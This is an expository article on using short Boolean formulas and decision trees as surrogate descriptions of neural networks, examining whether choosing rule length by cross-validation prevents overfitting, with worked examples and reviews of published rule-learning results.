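# Short rules as surrogates for neural networks: does choosing rule length by cross-validation prevent overfitting?

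## Short rules as descriptions of a neural network

In machine learning, a surrogate is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a more complicated model and used to describe it. Here the complicated model is a neural network, and the surrogate is a rule short enough for a person to read, such as a logical formula or a small decision tree. Whoever fits the rule has to decide how long it may get. On ordinary data, people often decide by cross-validation, which tests each candidate rule on cases not used to fit it. The question is whether cross-validation still prevents overfitting when the rule has to match a network's outputs instead of recorded facts.

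### The network and its surrogate

A neural network turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as "grant" or "refuse", through a long series of arithmetic steps. These steps use a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of known examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output and the network can be treated as a fixed function. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) treats the network as a black box that takes a list of numbers and returns one number, and its definitions do not refer to the network's internal structure. The *target network* is the network being described, and a *query* is one input given to it in order to record the output.

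Fitting a surrogate requires little more than the tools for fitting any other model. Someone collects inputs, queries the target network on each, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the resulting input-output pairs. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about explanations, shows the whole procedure in five lines of Python. The first two lines train a small network on a dataset, the third records the network's predicted labels for the same inputs, and the last two fit a decision tree to those predictions instead of the original labels. A decision tree is a branching set of questions that ends in an answer, and this one asks at most three questions per case.

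A survey by Vidal and Ferry (2026), *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, puts the task in one line. Call the network h. The surrogate is the rule g, out of some permitted set, that minimises

L(g, h) + λR(g),

where L measures how badly g matches h, R measures how complicated g is, and λ is the price of complication. A low price buys long rules. Most surrogates, Vidal and Ferry note, are empirical: the fitting asks for agreement with the network only on a finite set of inputs. A stricter kind has to reproduce the network's output on every input in the domain of interest. A short rule fitted to a sample is empirical, so its behaviour away from the sample is an open matter.

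The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a UK regulator, also describes a "seemingly unavoidable trade-off" in its guidance (*Annexe 3*) between a surrogate simple enough for people to understand and one complex enough to represent how the black box works as a whole.

### Formulas and how to count their length

A Boolean formula combines yes/no attributes with the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2023), in *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice*, give this one for a German dataset of loan decisions:

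¬(overdrawn ∧ long loan) ∨ manager

The attribute names are paraphrases. "Overdrawn" means that the applicant's checking account has a negative balance, "long loan" means that the requested term is above the median, and "manager" means that the applicant works at management level or similar. The formula grants the loan to everyone except non-managers who are both overdrawn and asking for a long loan.

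*Length* is the number of attribute symbols plus the number of connectives. Brackets don't count. The loan formula has three attributes and three connectives, so its length is 6. Thresholds can turn numerical data into attributes. A later paper, *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2024), uses attributes such as "this cell measurement is at least 6", each counting as one symbol. For decision trees, the corresponding measure is the number of nodes.

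A length cap of seven allows every formula that a cap of six allows, plus some more. The best formula under the larger cap therefore fits the sample at least as well, and usually a little better, so fit to the sample alone cannot determine which length to choose.

### Agreement with the network, agreement with the truth

*Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target network give the same output, and *disagreement* is one minus fidelity. *Accuracy*, by contrast, is the share of inputs on which a model's output matches the true label. If the network wrongly rejects a class of good borrowers, a rule with high fidelity rejects them too.

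Craven and Shavlik (1995) made this distinction in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, Trepan, queries a network and grows a decision tree to imitate it. They measured how often the tree matched the true labels on test cases and how often it matched the network. On heart-disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, while the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of cases. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree matched the true labels slightly more often (87.6%) than it matched the network (85.7%), though it was built to imitate the network.

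Eshbaugh found a wider gap, though with linear surrogates and numerical outputs. The scores are R², the share of variation that a model accounts for. A network predicting medical insurance costs scored 0.87 on the real costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. A linear surrogate fitted to the network scored 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 on the real costs. This is one dataset, with no spread over repeated runs, so the size of the difference deserves little weight. It does show that a surrogate with high fidelity can predict real outcomes less well than a model of the same form fitted directly to the data.

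Fidelity is the relevant measure when rules are meant to describe a network, and recent work on rule extraction reports it alongside the number of rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from a type of graph neural network, which classifies items partly by their links to other items. On Cora, a standard dataset of scientific papers and their citations, a competing method, LogicXGNN, reached 78.6% fidelity with 318 rules. The paper's own method reached 90.7% with 77 rules, which is still much longer than the one-line formula above.

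### Cross-validation, with numbers

Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* chapter describes the textbook procedure, K-fold cross-validation. This procedure splits the data into K non-overlapping parts and fits the model K times, each time on all parts but one, scoring it on the part left out. It then averages the K scores.

Suppose someone queries a network on 100 loan applications and wants to choose among formulas of length at most 1, 4, 8 and 16. With K = 5, each part holds 20 applications. For each length, the person finds the formula that best matches the network on 80 applications, counts its disagreements with the network on the other 20, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. If the counts for length 8 are 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3, the formulas disagree with the network on 12 of the 100 applications, or 12%. The table gives invented results of this kind for two networks,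 A and B, whose results differ only in the last row.

| Length at most | Disagreement on the fitting sample (A and B) | Held-out disagreement, network A | Held-out disagreement, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 15% | 15% |
| 8 | 7.5% | 12% | 12% |
| 16 | 2.5% | 15% | 10% |

Cross-validation picks the length with the lowest held-out figure: 8 for network A and 16 for network B. The person then fits one last formula of that length to all 100 applications and offers it as the description. (With so few inputs, a difference of two or three disagreements could easily be luck. A real comparison would need more.)

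### Two things called overfitting

Both networks in the table show overfitting in one common sense of the word, and only network A shows it in the other.

The first sense of overfitting is a gap, which Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022), in *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*, write as the loss on validation data minus the loss on training data, where "loss" is whatever measure of error the training uses. For rules, the *overfitting gap* is held-out disagreement minus disagreement on the fitting sample. For network A it goes from 1 percentage point at length 1 to 2.5, then 4.5, then 12.5. For network B it ends at 7.5. Some gap is normal, and Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli point out that the literature has no agreed size at which it becomes overfitting; they call it a judgement call. Strictly, the gap compares disagreement on the sample with disagreement over the whole source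 of inputs. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that a test score only estimates the latter, and that treating the estimate as the true value can hide noise in the test set or the effects of using the set repeatedly.

In the second sense, overfitting means that beyond some length, held-out disagreement rises while disagreement on the sample keeps falling. Tang's (2025) lecture slides, *Machine Learning*, define overfitting similarly, saying that a model overfits if some other model does worse on the training data but better on the test data. By this definition, the formula of length 16 overfits for network A, because the formula of length 8 does worse on the sample but better on the held-out data. For network B, none of the shorter formulas in the table meets this condition.

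Held-out disagreement can rise with rule length even when the gap is small, as Tang also notes. A long rule with 10% disagreement on the sample and 11% on held-out inputs has a gap of only one point, but it still overfits in this sense if a shorter rule gets 10.5% on both. The gap can also be large without such a rise. For network B, it widens from 4.5 points to 7.5 while the rule gets better at predicting the network. Dive into Deep Learning says the gap matters only to the extent that it prevents lower error on new cases. By that standard, the longer rule is the right choice for network B. Someone who wants the sample score to reflect the rule's quality accurately would be unhappy with length 16 for either network.

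The literature on short formulas uses both senses of overfitting. In the 2023 paper, Jaakkola and colleagues look for a gap, and halt the search when formulas start to do significantly better on training data than on test data. In *Dynamic Propositions*, Jaakkola and colleagues look for a rise in error, and stop when validation accuracy falls below its best value so far twice in a row.

### What Jaakkola and colleagues say about classifiers

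The 2023 paper is mainly about data labels, but one short section turns to explaining a classifier, "possibly black box", and treats two cases.

In the first case, the classifier takes only yes/no attributes as input and is run on every possible combination of them. Its outputs become the target for the same search through formulas of increasing length. Longer formulas disagree with the classifier less and less, until one matches it completely, generally at a very great length. Jaakkola and colleagues say that overfitting "is not an issue here", because the sample contains every possible input and the aim is to describe the classifier's exact behaviour, not an underlying phenomenon. There are no new inputs on which the formula could do worse. The difficulty is that the number of combinations doubles with each attribute, from 1,024 for ten attributes to about a million for twenty and about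 17 billion for 34, the number in one of the paper's own datasets.

In the second case, which is the practical one, a formula only has to behave like the classifier on inputs from the source the classifier will be used on, called the *input distribution*. Someone draws a sample from this distribution, queries the classifier on it and searches for formulas as before. The advice is now that "overfitting can be an issue so cross validation should be used". According to the section, formulas fitted to a particular input distribution will generally be more accurate on it, while formulas fitted with all combinations weighted equally should do best on average over all distributions.

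The section contains no experiment. All the formulas and overfitting results that the paper reports come from data labels. The following year, the same group twice repeated the suggestion to generate data with the black box and then explain that data, in *Dynamic Propositions* and in a footnote to *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2024). Both papers also fit their formulas to data labels. The recommendation to cross-validate is plausible, but in these papers it is an extrapolation from results on data labels.

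### The argument for transfer

Behind the extrapolation is an argument that nobody in this group spells out. It has four premises.

1. When the target is a data label, held-out error shows where extra length stops helping.
2. A network's outputs on sampled inputs are a labelled dataset like any other.
3. Held-out disagreement therefore estimates how often the rule and the network will disagree on new inputs.
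4. A rule chosen this way describes the network and not the sample.

The following sections test each premise separately. The premises have different kinds of support, and someone could accept the first three and still reject the fourth.

Premise 1 is a claim about experience with ordinary data, supported in part by the experiments of Jaakkola and colleagues. Premise 2 goes back at least to Craven and Shavlik, who treated describing a network as "an inductive learning problem" in which the network's function is the concept to learn. Vidal and Ferry rely on the same idea when they say that existing solvers for optimal trees and rule lists would work for surrogates once the network's outputs replace the true labels. But Craven and Shavlik also noted that, unlike a fixed dataset, a network can be queried at any input and as often as anyone likes. A file of 1,000 past loan decisions provides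 only those 1,000 examples.

Premise 3 is statistical, since scoring a fixed rule on fresh inputs amounts to estimating an average, as Dive into Deep Learning explains, and the estimate improves with more inputs. The score supports conclusions about later inputs only if they come from the same source as the fresh ones, or if we assume something about how the two sources are related. The score also does not separate two causes of disagreement. A rule can disagree with the network because no rule of its length fits the network (approximation error) or because a finite sample led us to choose the wrong rule (estimation error).

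Premise 4 requires more than a good score. In the invented example, cross-validation chose length 8 for network A, with 12% held-out disagreement. Someone reading the formula might conclude that "this network refuses overdrawn applicants who want long loans." That reader is inferring what the network does from how often the formula agrees with it, and assuming that the 12% of cases where they disagree do not undermine the conclusion.

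## Rule length and overfitting when the target is data labels

Premise 1 of the argument for transfer is that, on ordinary labelled data, held-out error shows how far extra rule length helps. Jaakkola and colleagues' experiments on short formulas mostly support this premise, but they give less support to the usual reason for believing it, that long rules overfit and short rules are safe.

### The 2023 search, step by step

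The 2023 experiments use three public datasets: 1,000 German loan decisions, 683 breast tumours labelled benign or not, and 351 radar readings of the ionosphere labelled good or not.

The first step turns every column into yes/no attributes. A column of categories, such as type of employment, becomes one attribute per category, and a numerical column becomes a single attribute for whether the value is above the median. The loan data then have 68 attributes, the tumour data 9 and the radar data 34.

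Next, a random split puts half of the cases in a training set and half in a test set. For each length cap, an answer-set solver then finds the formula that makes the fewest errors on the training set, choosing the shortest if several tie. The user of such a solver specifies what counts as a solution and which solutions are better, and the program does the search. Here, any well-formed formula within the cap counts as a solution. The solver can rule out whole groups of formulas without trying each one, but it still guarantees that no formula within the cap makes fewer training errors than the one it returns. An incomplete search therefore can't explain a formula's poor performance on new cases.

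Finally, the researchers record the winning formula's error on the test half, raise the cap by one and search again. They repeat the procedure ten times with fresh random halves, and plot the first run and the average of all ten. They call this cross-validation, although it is repeated random halving rather than K-fold cross-validation.

Reading the plots of the first run, they suggest these lengths:

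| Dataset | Suggested length | Error on the test half | Lowest error they quote from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 6 | 0.27 | 0.24 (neural network) |
| Breast tumours | 8 | 0.047 | 0.026 (naive Bayes) |
| Ionosphere | 7 | 0.14 | 0.04 (neural network) |

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats the attributes as independent evidence. Jaakkola and colleagues describe the errors on the first two datasets as similar to those of other methods. That's fair for the loans, but on the other dataset 0.047 is nearly twice 0.026. They attribute the larger difference on the radar data to splitting real-valued signals at the median, which is crude.

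The tumour formula is

¬(((thick clumps ∧ bare nuclei) ∨ large epithelial cells) ∧ irregular shape)

where each paraphrased attribute means that a measurement is above its median. Read aloud, the formula calls a tumour benign unless the shape score is high and, in addition, either the epithelial cells are large or the clump thickness and the bare-nuclei score are both high. It takes a moment to work through, but a doctor could check it against a patient's file.

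### A plateau, and no clear rise

In all six plots, training error keeps falling as the formulas get longer, while test error falls at first and then stays roughly the same. This is overfitting only in the sense that the gap between training and test error widens, since test error never clearly rises. Somewhat longer formulas would have predicted new cases about as well as the chosen ones, so the reason to prefer the shorter ones is that people can read them.

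This supports premise 1, with a qualification. The test curve showed where extra length stopped helping, but a flat stretch has no single best point, and the researchers chose by eye, writing that they "might choose" lengths of 6, 8 and 7.

The errors in the table are also slightly too low, because for each dataset the researchers picked the rule length from the test curve of one split and then reported the error on that same test half. Some lengths do better on that half by chance, and picking from the curve favours them. The effect is probably small because there were so few lengths to choose from, but it can't be measured with the 2023 design.

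### Why small groups of cases overfit

Jaakkola and colleagues also explain the gap mathematically. A cell is the set of all cases with the same answers to every yes/no attribute. A formula depends only on these attributes, so it gives every case in a cell the same answer. If 70% of the applicants in a cell get the loan, the best possible answer is "grant", which is wrong for the other 30%. If every possible distribution were equally likely, the ideal formula would be wrong on 25% of cases on average.

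Now suppose the sample has only two applicants from this cell. An unlimited formula gives each cell its majority answer. With probability 0.58 the two have the same label and the formula makes no error on them. With probability 0.42 they differ, and it gets one of the two wrong. The expected sample error is 0.42 × ½ = 0.21, well below the true 0.3. For a cell of m cases in which a share p are positive, the general expression is

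E(m, p) = Σ C(m, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ · min(k, m − k)/m,

summed over every k from 0 to m. Here k is the number of positive cases, and C(m, k) counts the ways of choosing them. The sum in the 2023 paper leaves out k = m/2, the tie, but its numerical values are right only if the tie is in. Without it, E(2, 0.7) would be 0.

The expression covers only the sample. The same cell also does worse on new cases than it should, because a small sample sometimes has the wrong majority. Working out both sides for p = 0.7, with ties going to "grant", gives:

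| Sampled cases in the cell | Expected error on the sample | Expected error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.336 |
| 4 | 0.254 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.319 |

Both columns approach 0.3 as the cell fills up. The whole effect depends on labels that vary among cases with identical attributes.

Rule length affects overfitting because a short formula can use only a few attributes. Three Boolean attributes have 8 combinations of values, so 500 training cases give an average of more than 60 per combination. Ten attributes have 1,024 combinations, with an average of about half a case each, and a formula long enough to treat every combination separately can memorise the sample.

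Their Theorem 2 turns this into a bound. Let n be the sample size, wₜ the share of the population in cell t, and pₜ the share of that cell with a positive label. The ideal formula's expected error on the sample is then at least

(true ideal error) − (1/√n) Σ √(pₜ(1 − pₜ)wₜ).

Since pₜ(1 − pₜ) is never more than ¼, and the square roots of the shares add up to at most the square root of the number of cells, the shortfall is at most

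½ √(number of cells / n).

For 1,000 cases, this is about 0.045 with 8 cells and 0.51 with 1,024 cells. The second value is uninformative because the ideal error can't exceed 0.5.

A companion result shows that the shortfall is at least about 0.13 when there are far more cells than cases, the population is spread thinly over the cells, and labels within each cell are coin tosses. In the extreme case the actual shortfall is close to 0.5, because nearly every sampled case is the only one in its cell and the formula fits it perfectly.

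The 0.045 figure understates the risk of overfitting for two reasons. It compares sample error with the best achievable error, but the overfitting gap, between error on new cases and error in the sample, is larger. For a cell of four cases in the table, the shortfall is 0.046 and the overfitting gap is 0.079. More importantly, the bound applies only if the three attributes were fixed in advance. The loan data have 68 attributes, and so 50,116 possible sets of three, and searching for the best set gives far more chances to fit noise than the bound accounts for.

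### The 2024 follow-up with separate holdout data

In *Dynamic Propositions*, Jaakkola and colleagues repaired the double use of the test half. They divided each dataset into ten parts and set one part aside as holdout data. They split the other 90% at random into 70% for fitting and 30% for validation, and raised the length until two low validation scores in a row stopped the search. Then they took the shortest length with the winning validation score, fitted a new formula of that length to the full 90%, and scored it once on the holdout part. Each of the ten parts had its turn as the holdout. (As printed, the instruction for choosing the length refers to one of the formulas that triggered the stop. For runs that hit the time limit, the length is the one with the best validation score, and that is presumably the intention throughout.)

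The seven datasets cover bank marketing, breast cancer, diabetes, German credit, heart disease, hepatitis and student dropout. The researchers also compared three ways of turning numbers into attributes. The median method splits at the median, as in 2023. The pivot method lets the solver choose any threshold, such as "glucose at least 158". The interval method lets the solver choose both ends of a range, such as "age between 25 and 60". The table gives the average length of the ten final formulas for each dataset.

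| Dataset | Median | Pivot | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Breast cancer | 8.8 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| German credit | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Heart disease | 4.2 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Hepatitis | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Student dropout | 7.1 | 6.9 | 4.1 |

These are very short. For hepatitis, the example formula under both the median and the pivot method is a single attribute.

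The researchers compared the formulas with random forests, in which many decision trees vote, and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Both kinds of classifier can contain thousands of trees. The formulas' average holdout accuracy was within one percentage point of these methods on bank marketing and about four points away on German credit, the largest difference among the seven datasets. In the same year, Jaakkola and colleagues tried a faster method that first selects attributes and then computes the best formula over them. Its accuracy was again similar to that of random forests and XGBoost in most of the 12 experiments.

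This is better evidence for premise 1 than the 2023 plots, because the holdout data had no part in choosing the length. However, the searches were slow, and runs on student dropout usually reached the 72-hour limit before meeting the stopping rule. Some of the short lengths in that row may therefore reflect the time limit and be little evidence about overfitting.

The comparison of the three methods is more relevant to whether rule length controls overfitting. The pivot and interval methods can express everything the median method can and much more, but on several datasets their holdout accuracy was no better, or slightly worse. Jaakkola and colleagues conclude that more expressive conditions overfit more easily at the same rule length. They also suspect that the final step contributes to overfitting, because refitting on the full 90% of the data chooses new thresholds with no validation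 data left to check them.

The first explanation makes sense given how many conditions are available at the same rule length. In one dataset, ages range from 21 to 81. "Age above the median" is one condition, while thresholds offer 61 conditions and intervals 1,891, all of length 1. Capping rule length therefore limits flexibility only if the set of possible conditions is fixed. The extra flexibility can also help. On student dropout, where the useful cut-off for courses passed was 2 and the median was 5, the pivot and interval methods did significantly better.

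### Wide searches at a fixed length

Even a formula of length 1 can overfit if the search has enough candidates. Suppose 100 loan applications have labels decided by coin toss and 68 attributes unrelated to the labels. Each attribute has a 2.8% chance of matching the labels in 60 or more cases. If the attributes are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them does. A search through all 68 will therefore probably find a length-1 rule with a sample error of 40% or less, but that rule will be wrong half the time on new applications.

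*Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* (Možina et al., 2006) describes the same mechanism in rule learning generally. Even if each rule's score is an unbiased estimate, the best score among many rules is too high.

Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, found that a more extensive search for rules led to lower accuracy on new cases in many of the real datasets they examined. They proposed starting with a greedy search, which builds a rule by always taking the most promising next step, and widening it in stages until a stopping criterion is met. If their finding holds everywhere, it is a problem for an answer-set solver, which guarantees the same result as trying every formula.

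A wider search doesn't always lower accuracy. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, pointed out that the 1995 study had used only one formula for scoring candidate rules and no exhaustive search. They tried nine scoring formulas on 22 datasets, with searches ranging from greedy to exhaustive. As the search widened, accuracy improved when rules were scored by precision (the share of covered cases that belong to the right class) or by the odds ratio, but fell with more complex scores, which they had tuned in earlier work.

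The gains were partly due to a low starting point. With the odds ratio, average accuracy stayed below 79% even under exhaustive search, while one of the tuned scores lost accuracy and still stayed above 80%. Janssen and Fürnkranz think that a good score for greedy search has to reflect both how good a rule is now and how good it could become with more conditions. A score for exhaustive search only has to measure how good the rule is now.

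One of their side experiments, which allowed only one rule per class plus a default answer, is closer to the single formulas discussed here. Exhaustive search improved results for every scoring formula but one. With precision as the scoring formula, it raised accuracy from 64.7% to 68.6% and the average number of conditions from 6.8 to 9.6.

### What the Occam theorem proves

A well-known theorem supports the idea that shorter hypotheses are less likely to overfit. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) showed in *Occam's razor* that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits all the observations is also an efficient method of learning, meaning that its hypotheses will probably predict new cases well.

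Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, give a proof that takes only a few lines. Call a rule bad if its error on new cases is above ε. The chance that one particular bad rule fits m random cases without a mistake is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If there are N candidate rules, the chance that any bad one does so is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ. This falls below δ once

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

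A formula of length up to 7 over 34 attributes is a string of at most seven symbols drawn from 37, so there are fewer than 100 billion candidates. With ε set to 10% and δ to 5%, about 283 cases are enough for length up to 7, and about 536 for length up to 14. The number of cases needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to length, which looks like a solid reason to prefer short rules.

But the theorem as stated applies only to rules that fit the sample perfectly, and none of the formulas in the 2023 results fits perfectly. A similar counting argument covers imperfect rules, but its guarantee is much weaker. With 175 training cases, about half of the radar data, sample error and true error could still differ by 29 percentage points at length 7. In practice, held-out data give a far more precise estimate of the true error.

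The proof also doesn't use the rules' length, only their number, N. Someone who listed 100 billion very long formulas before seeing the data, and chose only from that list, would get the same guarantee. In his *Learning From Data* lectures, Abu-Mostafa explains that when people call something simple, they have a single hypothesis in mind, while the proofs are about the simplicity of the whole set of hypotheses.

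Philosophers still disagree about what role simplicity plays in learning. In 2020, Daniel Herrmann proposed "Anti-Occam" algorithms, which choose only among the most complex hypotheses and, he argued, learn equally well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that these algorithms aren't well defined, because a hypothesis can have endlessly many longer descriptions and there may be no most complex one. They agree with Herrmann, though, that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses more likely to be true. They defend ordering hypotheses by length because it is convenient. Length starts at zero, and if we raise the cap step by step, we eventually include the right hypothesis without knowing anything about it beforehand. The searches with rising length caps work this way.

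Counting candidates also explains why intervals overfit at equal length. In the calculation above, each symbol adds ln 37, or about 3.6, to ln N. A free choice among 1,891 age intervals adds another 7.5. A single interval condition therefore adds about as much to ln N as three median conditions, even though it is only as long as one.

### When longer rules do better

Stecher, Janssen and Fürnkranz (2016) question the preference for short rules in *Shorter Rules Are Better, Aren't They?* They dispute the assumption that a longer rule must be more specific. Adding a condition to an "and" rule cannot increase the number of cases it covers, but a different rule with more conditions may cover more cases than a short one. A rule with three conditions that each hold for 95% of poisonous mushrooms covers at least 85% of them, whereas a one-condition rule about a rare smell covers only the few that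 have it.

Their longer rules come from "inverted heuristics". Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, explain that conventional scoring favors excluding negative cases quickly, while the inverted version puts more emphasis on keeping positive cases covered. This produces fewer rules, which are considerably longer and cover more cases on average. In a stroke example from Fürnkranz's lecture slides (2024), the usual scoring picks out the Barthel index, which measures how well a patient manages everyday tasks, and fibrinogen, a clotting protein. The inverted scoring adds age, diastolic blood pressure and cholesterol.

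These examples show that longer rules aren't necessarily narrower, but they don't establish that the longer rules predict better. Whether people prefer simple rules is a separate question. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim found no strong preference for them in a crowdsourcing study with about 3,000 judgements.

A study of medical diagnosis in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004) did find higher accuracy with long rules. On 52,119 headache cases with 45 possible diagnoses, a method called PRIMEROSE5.0 produced rules with an average length of 8.8 and an accuracy of 95.2%. Two standard methods, whose rules averaged just under 5 in length, reached 86% and 87%. The suggested reason is that rare diseases may have no short rule. Length can't be the whole explanation, however, because two earlier versions of PRIMEROSE had average lengths of 5.3 and 7.3 but the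 same accuracy, 88.3%. The dataset is also about fifty times the size of the German loan data, and longer rules are less likely to overfit when there are more cases.

### Validated short rules against long rule sets

The broadest test of premise 1 is *Finding a short and accurate decision rule in disjunctive normal form* (Rijnbeek and Kors, 2010), from outside the Jaakkola group. It presents EXPLORE, an algorithm that searches exhaustively for a rule made of "and" groups joined by "or". EXPLORE fits rules on two thirds of the training data and scores them on the remaining third, adding one condition at a time until the validation score fails to improve. Then it fits a rule of the selected length to all the training data. Rijnbeek and Kors compared it with eight other rule learners on 12 datasets, using ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation with test cases that played no part in the choice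 of length.

| Learner | Average number of conditions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EXPLORE | 3.6 | 86.9% |
| 1R | 5.5 | 82.9% |
| RIPPER | 7.8 | 86.0% |
| SL2 | 10.9 | 84.1% |
| C4.5R | 23.6 | 85.8% |
| PART | 26.2 | 85.6% |
| CBA | 45.0 | 81.8% |
| CN2 | 76.6 | 84.3% |
| RISE | 1,920.2 | 86.0% |

The shortest rules have the highest average accuracy, and Rijnbeek and Kors present this as evidence against Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, since their own search is exhaustive. In their view, exhaustive search is safe as long as something limits its depth, as the validation set does in EXPLORE. However, the overall differences between EXPLORE and four of the other methods (C4.5R, PART, RIPPER and RISE) were not statistically significant.

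Further down the table, accuracy does not rise or fall steadily with length. RISE, with nearly two thousand conditions, does as well on average as RIPPER with eight. RISE was significantly more accurate than EXPLORE on three datasets. On the wine data, it reached 96.8% with 256 conditions, against EXPLORE's 94.1% with about three. On diabetes and liver disease, it was about four points worse. RISE combines its rules by weighted voting, so its large rule set is very different from a single long formula that has memorised its sample.

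Held-out error can only compare the lengths tried, so stopping at the first failure to improve can also miss a good rule. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two attributes holds, and all four combinations are equally common. The best rule with one condition is right 50% of the time. The best rules with two and three conditions are both right 75% of the time, and a rule with four, (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B), is always right. EXPLORE would stop at three conditions and never try four. The stopping rule in *Dynamic Propositions*, which waits for two scores below the best, would continue past this plateau.

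On one of the 12 datasets, the voting records of US politicians, validation led to rules that were too long. EXPLORE used 4.2 conditions on average and reached 96.3% accuracy, while RIPPER reached 96.7% with 1.4 conditions and 1R, which uses a single attribute, reached 97.0%. The dataset has only 232 cases, and the validation set in each run held about 70 of them, so classifying one case differently changed the validation score by more than the 0.7 percentage points between the best and worst of the three methods.

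## What overfitting means when the target is a network's output

Premise 2 of the argument for transfer is that a network's outputs on sampled inputs are a labelled dataset like any other. However, a network always gives identical inputs the same output, whereas a bank can make different decisions about two applicants with identical attributes. Jaakkola and colleagues' explanation of overfitting, with its expected errors E(m, p) and its bound on the shortfall, depends on labels that vary within a cell. If the network's inputs are exactly the yes/no attributes available to the rule, each cell has a single label and the shortfall is zero, so there can seem to be nothing left to overfit.

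A rule can overfit a network's outputs even when the labels contain no noise. Domingos, in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, calls it a common misconception that noise causes overfitting, although noise can make it worse. His counterexample is a Boolean formula that joins all the attribute values of each training example labelled "true" with "and", then joins the resulting terms with "or". The formula is right on every training example and wrong on every positive example outside the training set, even if all the labels are correct. A table of a network's answers to the queries, with "no" for every other input, would overfit in the same way.

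### A network small enough to check by hand

An invented network shows how much this matters. It has ten yes/no inputs, x1 to x10, and all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. Its output is

majority(x1, x2, x3) XOR (x4 ∧ x5 ∧ x6 ∧ x7).

The majority is "yes" when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are true. XOR means "exactly one of the two is true", so the network outputs the majority answer unless x4 to x7 are all true, in which case it outputs the opposite. This reversal affects one in 16 input combinations. The last three variables, x8 to x10, have no effect.

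| Length | Formula | Disagreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | 28.1% |
| 5 | x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) | 17.2% |
| 9 | (x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3)) ∨ (x2 ∧ x3), the majority | 6.25% |
| 17 | majority ∨ (x4 ∧ x5 ∧ x6 ∧ x7) | 3.1% |
| 36 | (majority ∨ A) ∧ ¬(majority ∧ A), where A is x4 ∧ x5 ∧ x6 ∧ x7 | 0 |

The attribute x1 differs from the majority on a quarter of inputs. It disagrees with the network when it differs from the majority and there is no reversal, or when it matches the majority and there is a reversal. The first figure is therefore ¼ × 15/16 + ¾ × 1/16 = 0.281.

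No formula of length 1, 5 or 9 does better than the one in the table. Lengths 10 to 16 bring no improvement, because a rule has to use all of x4 to x7 to beat the majority. When three of them are true, the reversal happens half the time, so a rule that leaves out the fourth does no better by predicting a reversal.

### Inputs that nobody queried

Call each combination of attribute values an input type, and let μ(t) be the probability of type t. The chance that n random queries all miss t is (1 − μ(t))ⁿ. The expected share of future inputs whose type the sample has missed is therefore

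Σ μ(t)(1 − μ(t))ⁿ,

summed over all types. For the toy network this is simply (1023/1024)ⁿ. A lookup table that answers "no" on unseen types is wrong on half of them, because the network's output is "yes" for half of all inputs.

| Random queries | Expected share of inputs with unseen types | Lookup table's disagreement on the sample | Lookup table's expected disagreement on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
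| 100 | 91% | 0 | 45% |
| 500 | 61% | 0 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 0 | 19% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 0 | 7% |
| 5,000 | 0.8% | 0 | 0.4% |

The majority formula, with nine symbols, disagrees with the network on 6.25% of inputs. The table needs more than 2,100 random queries, about twice the number of input types, to do better. A sample can leave more types unseen than average, but rarely many more. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) showed that the chance of the unseen share exceeding its expected value by more than s is below exp(−ns²), where n is the number of queries. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. With 1,000 queries, the chance that the unseen share exceeds 48% is under one in 20,000.

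Real inputs aren't spread evenly, and Domingos points out that this often makes learning easier. But it doesn't always remove the problem. Suppose ten common types make up half of all inputs and a million rare types share the other half. Then 1,000 queries will almost certainly cover the common types, but nearly 50% of future inputs will still belong to types that were never queried.

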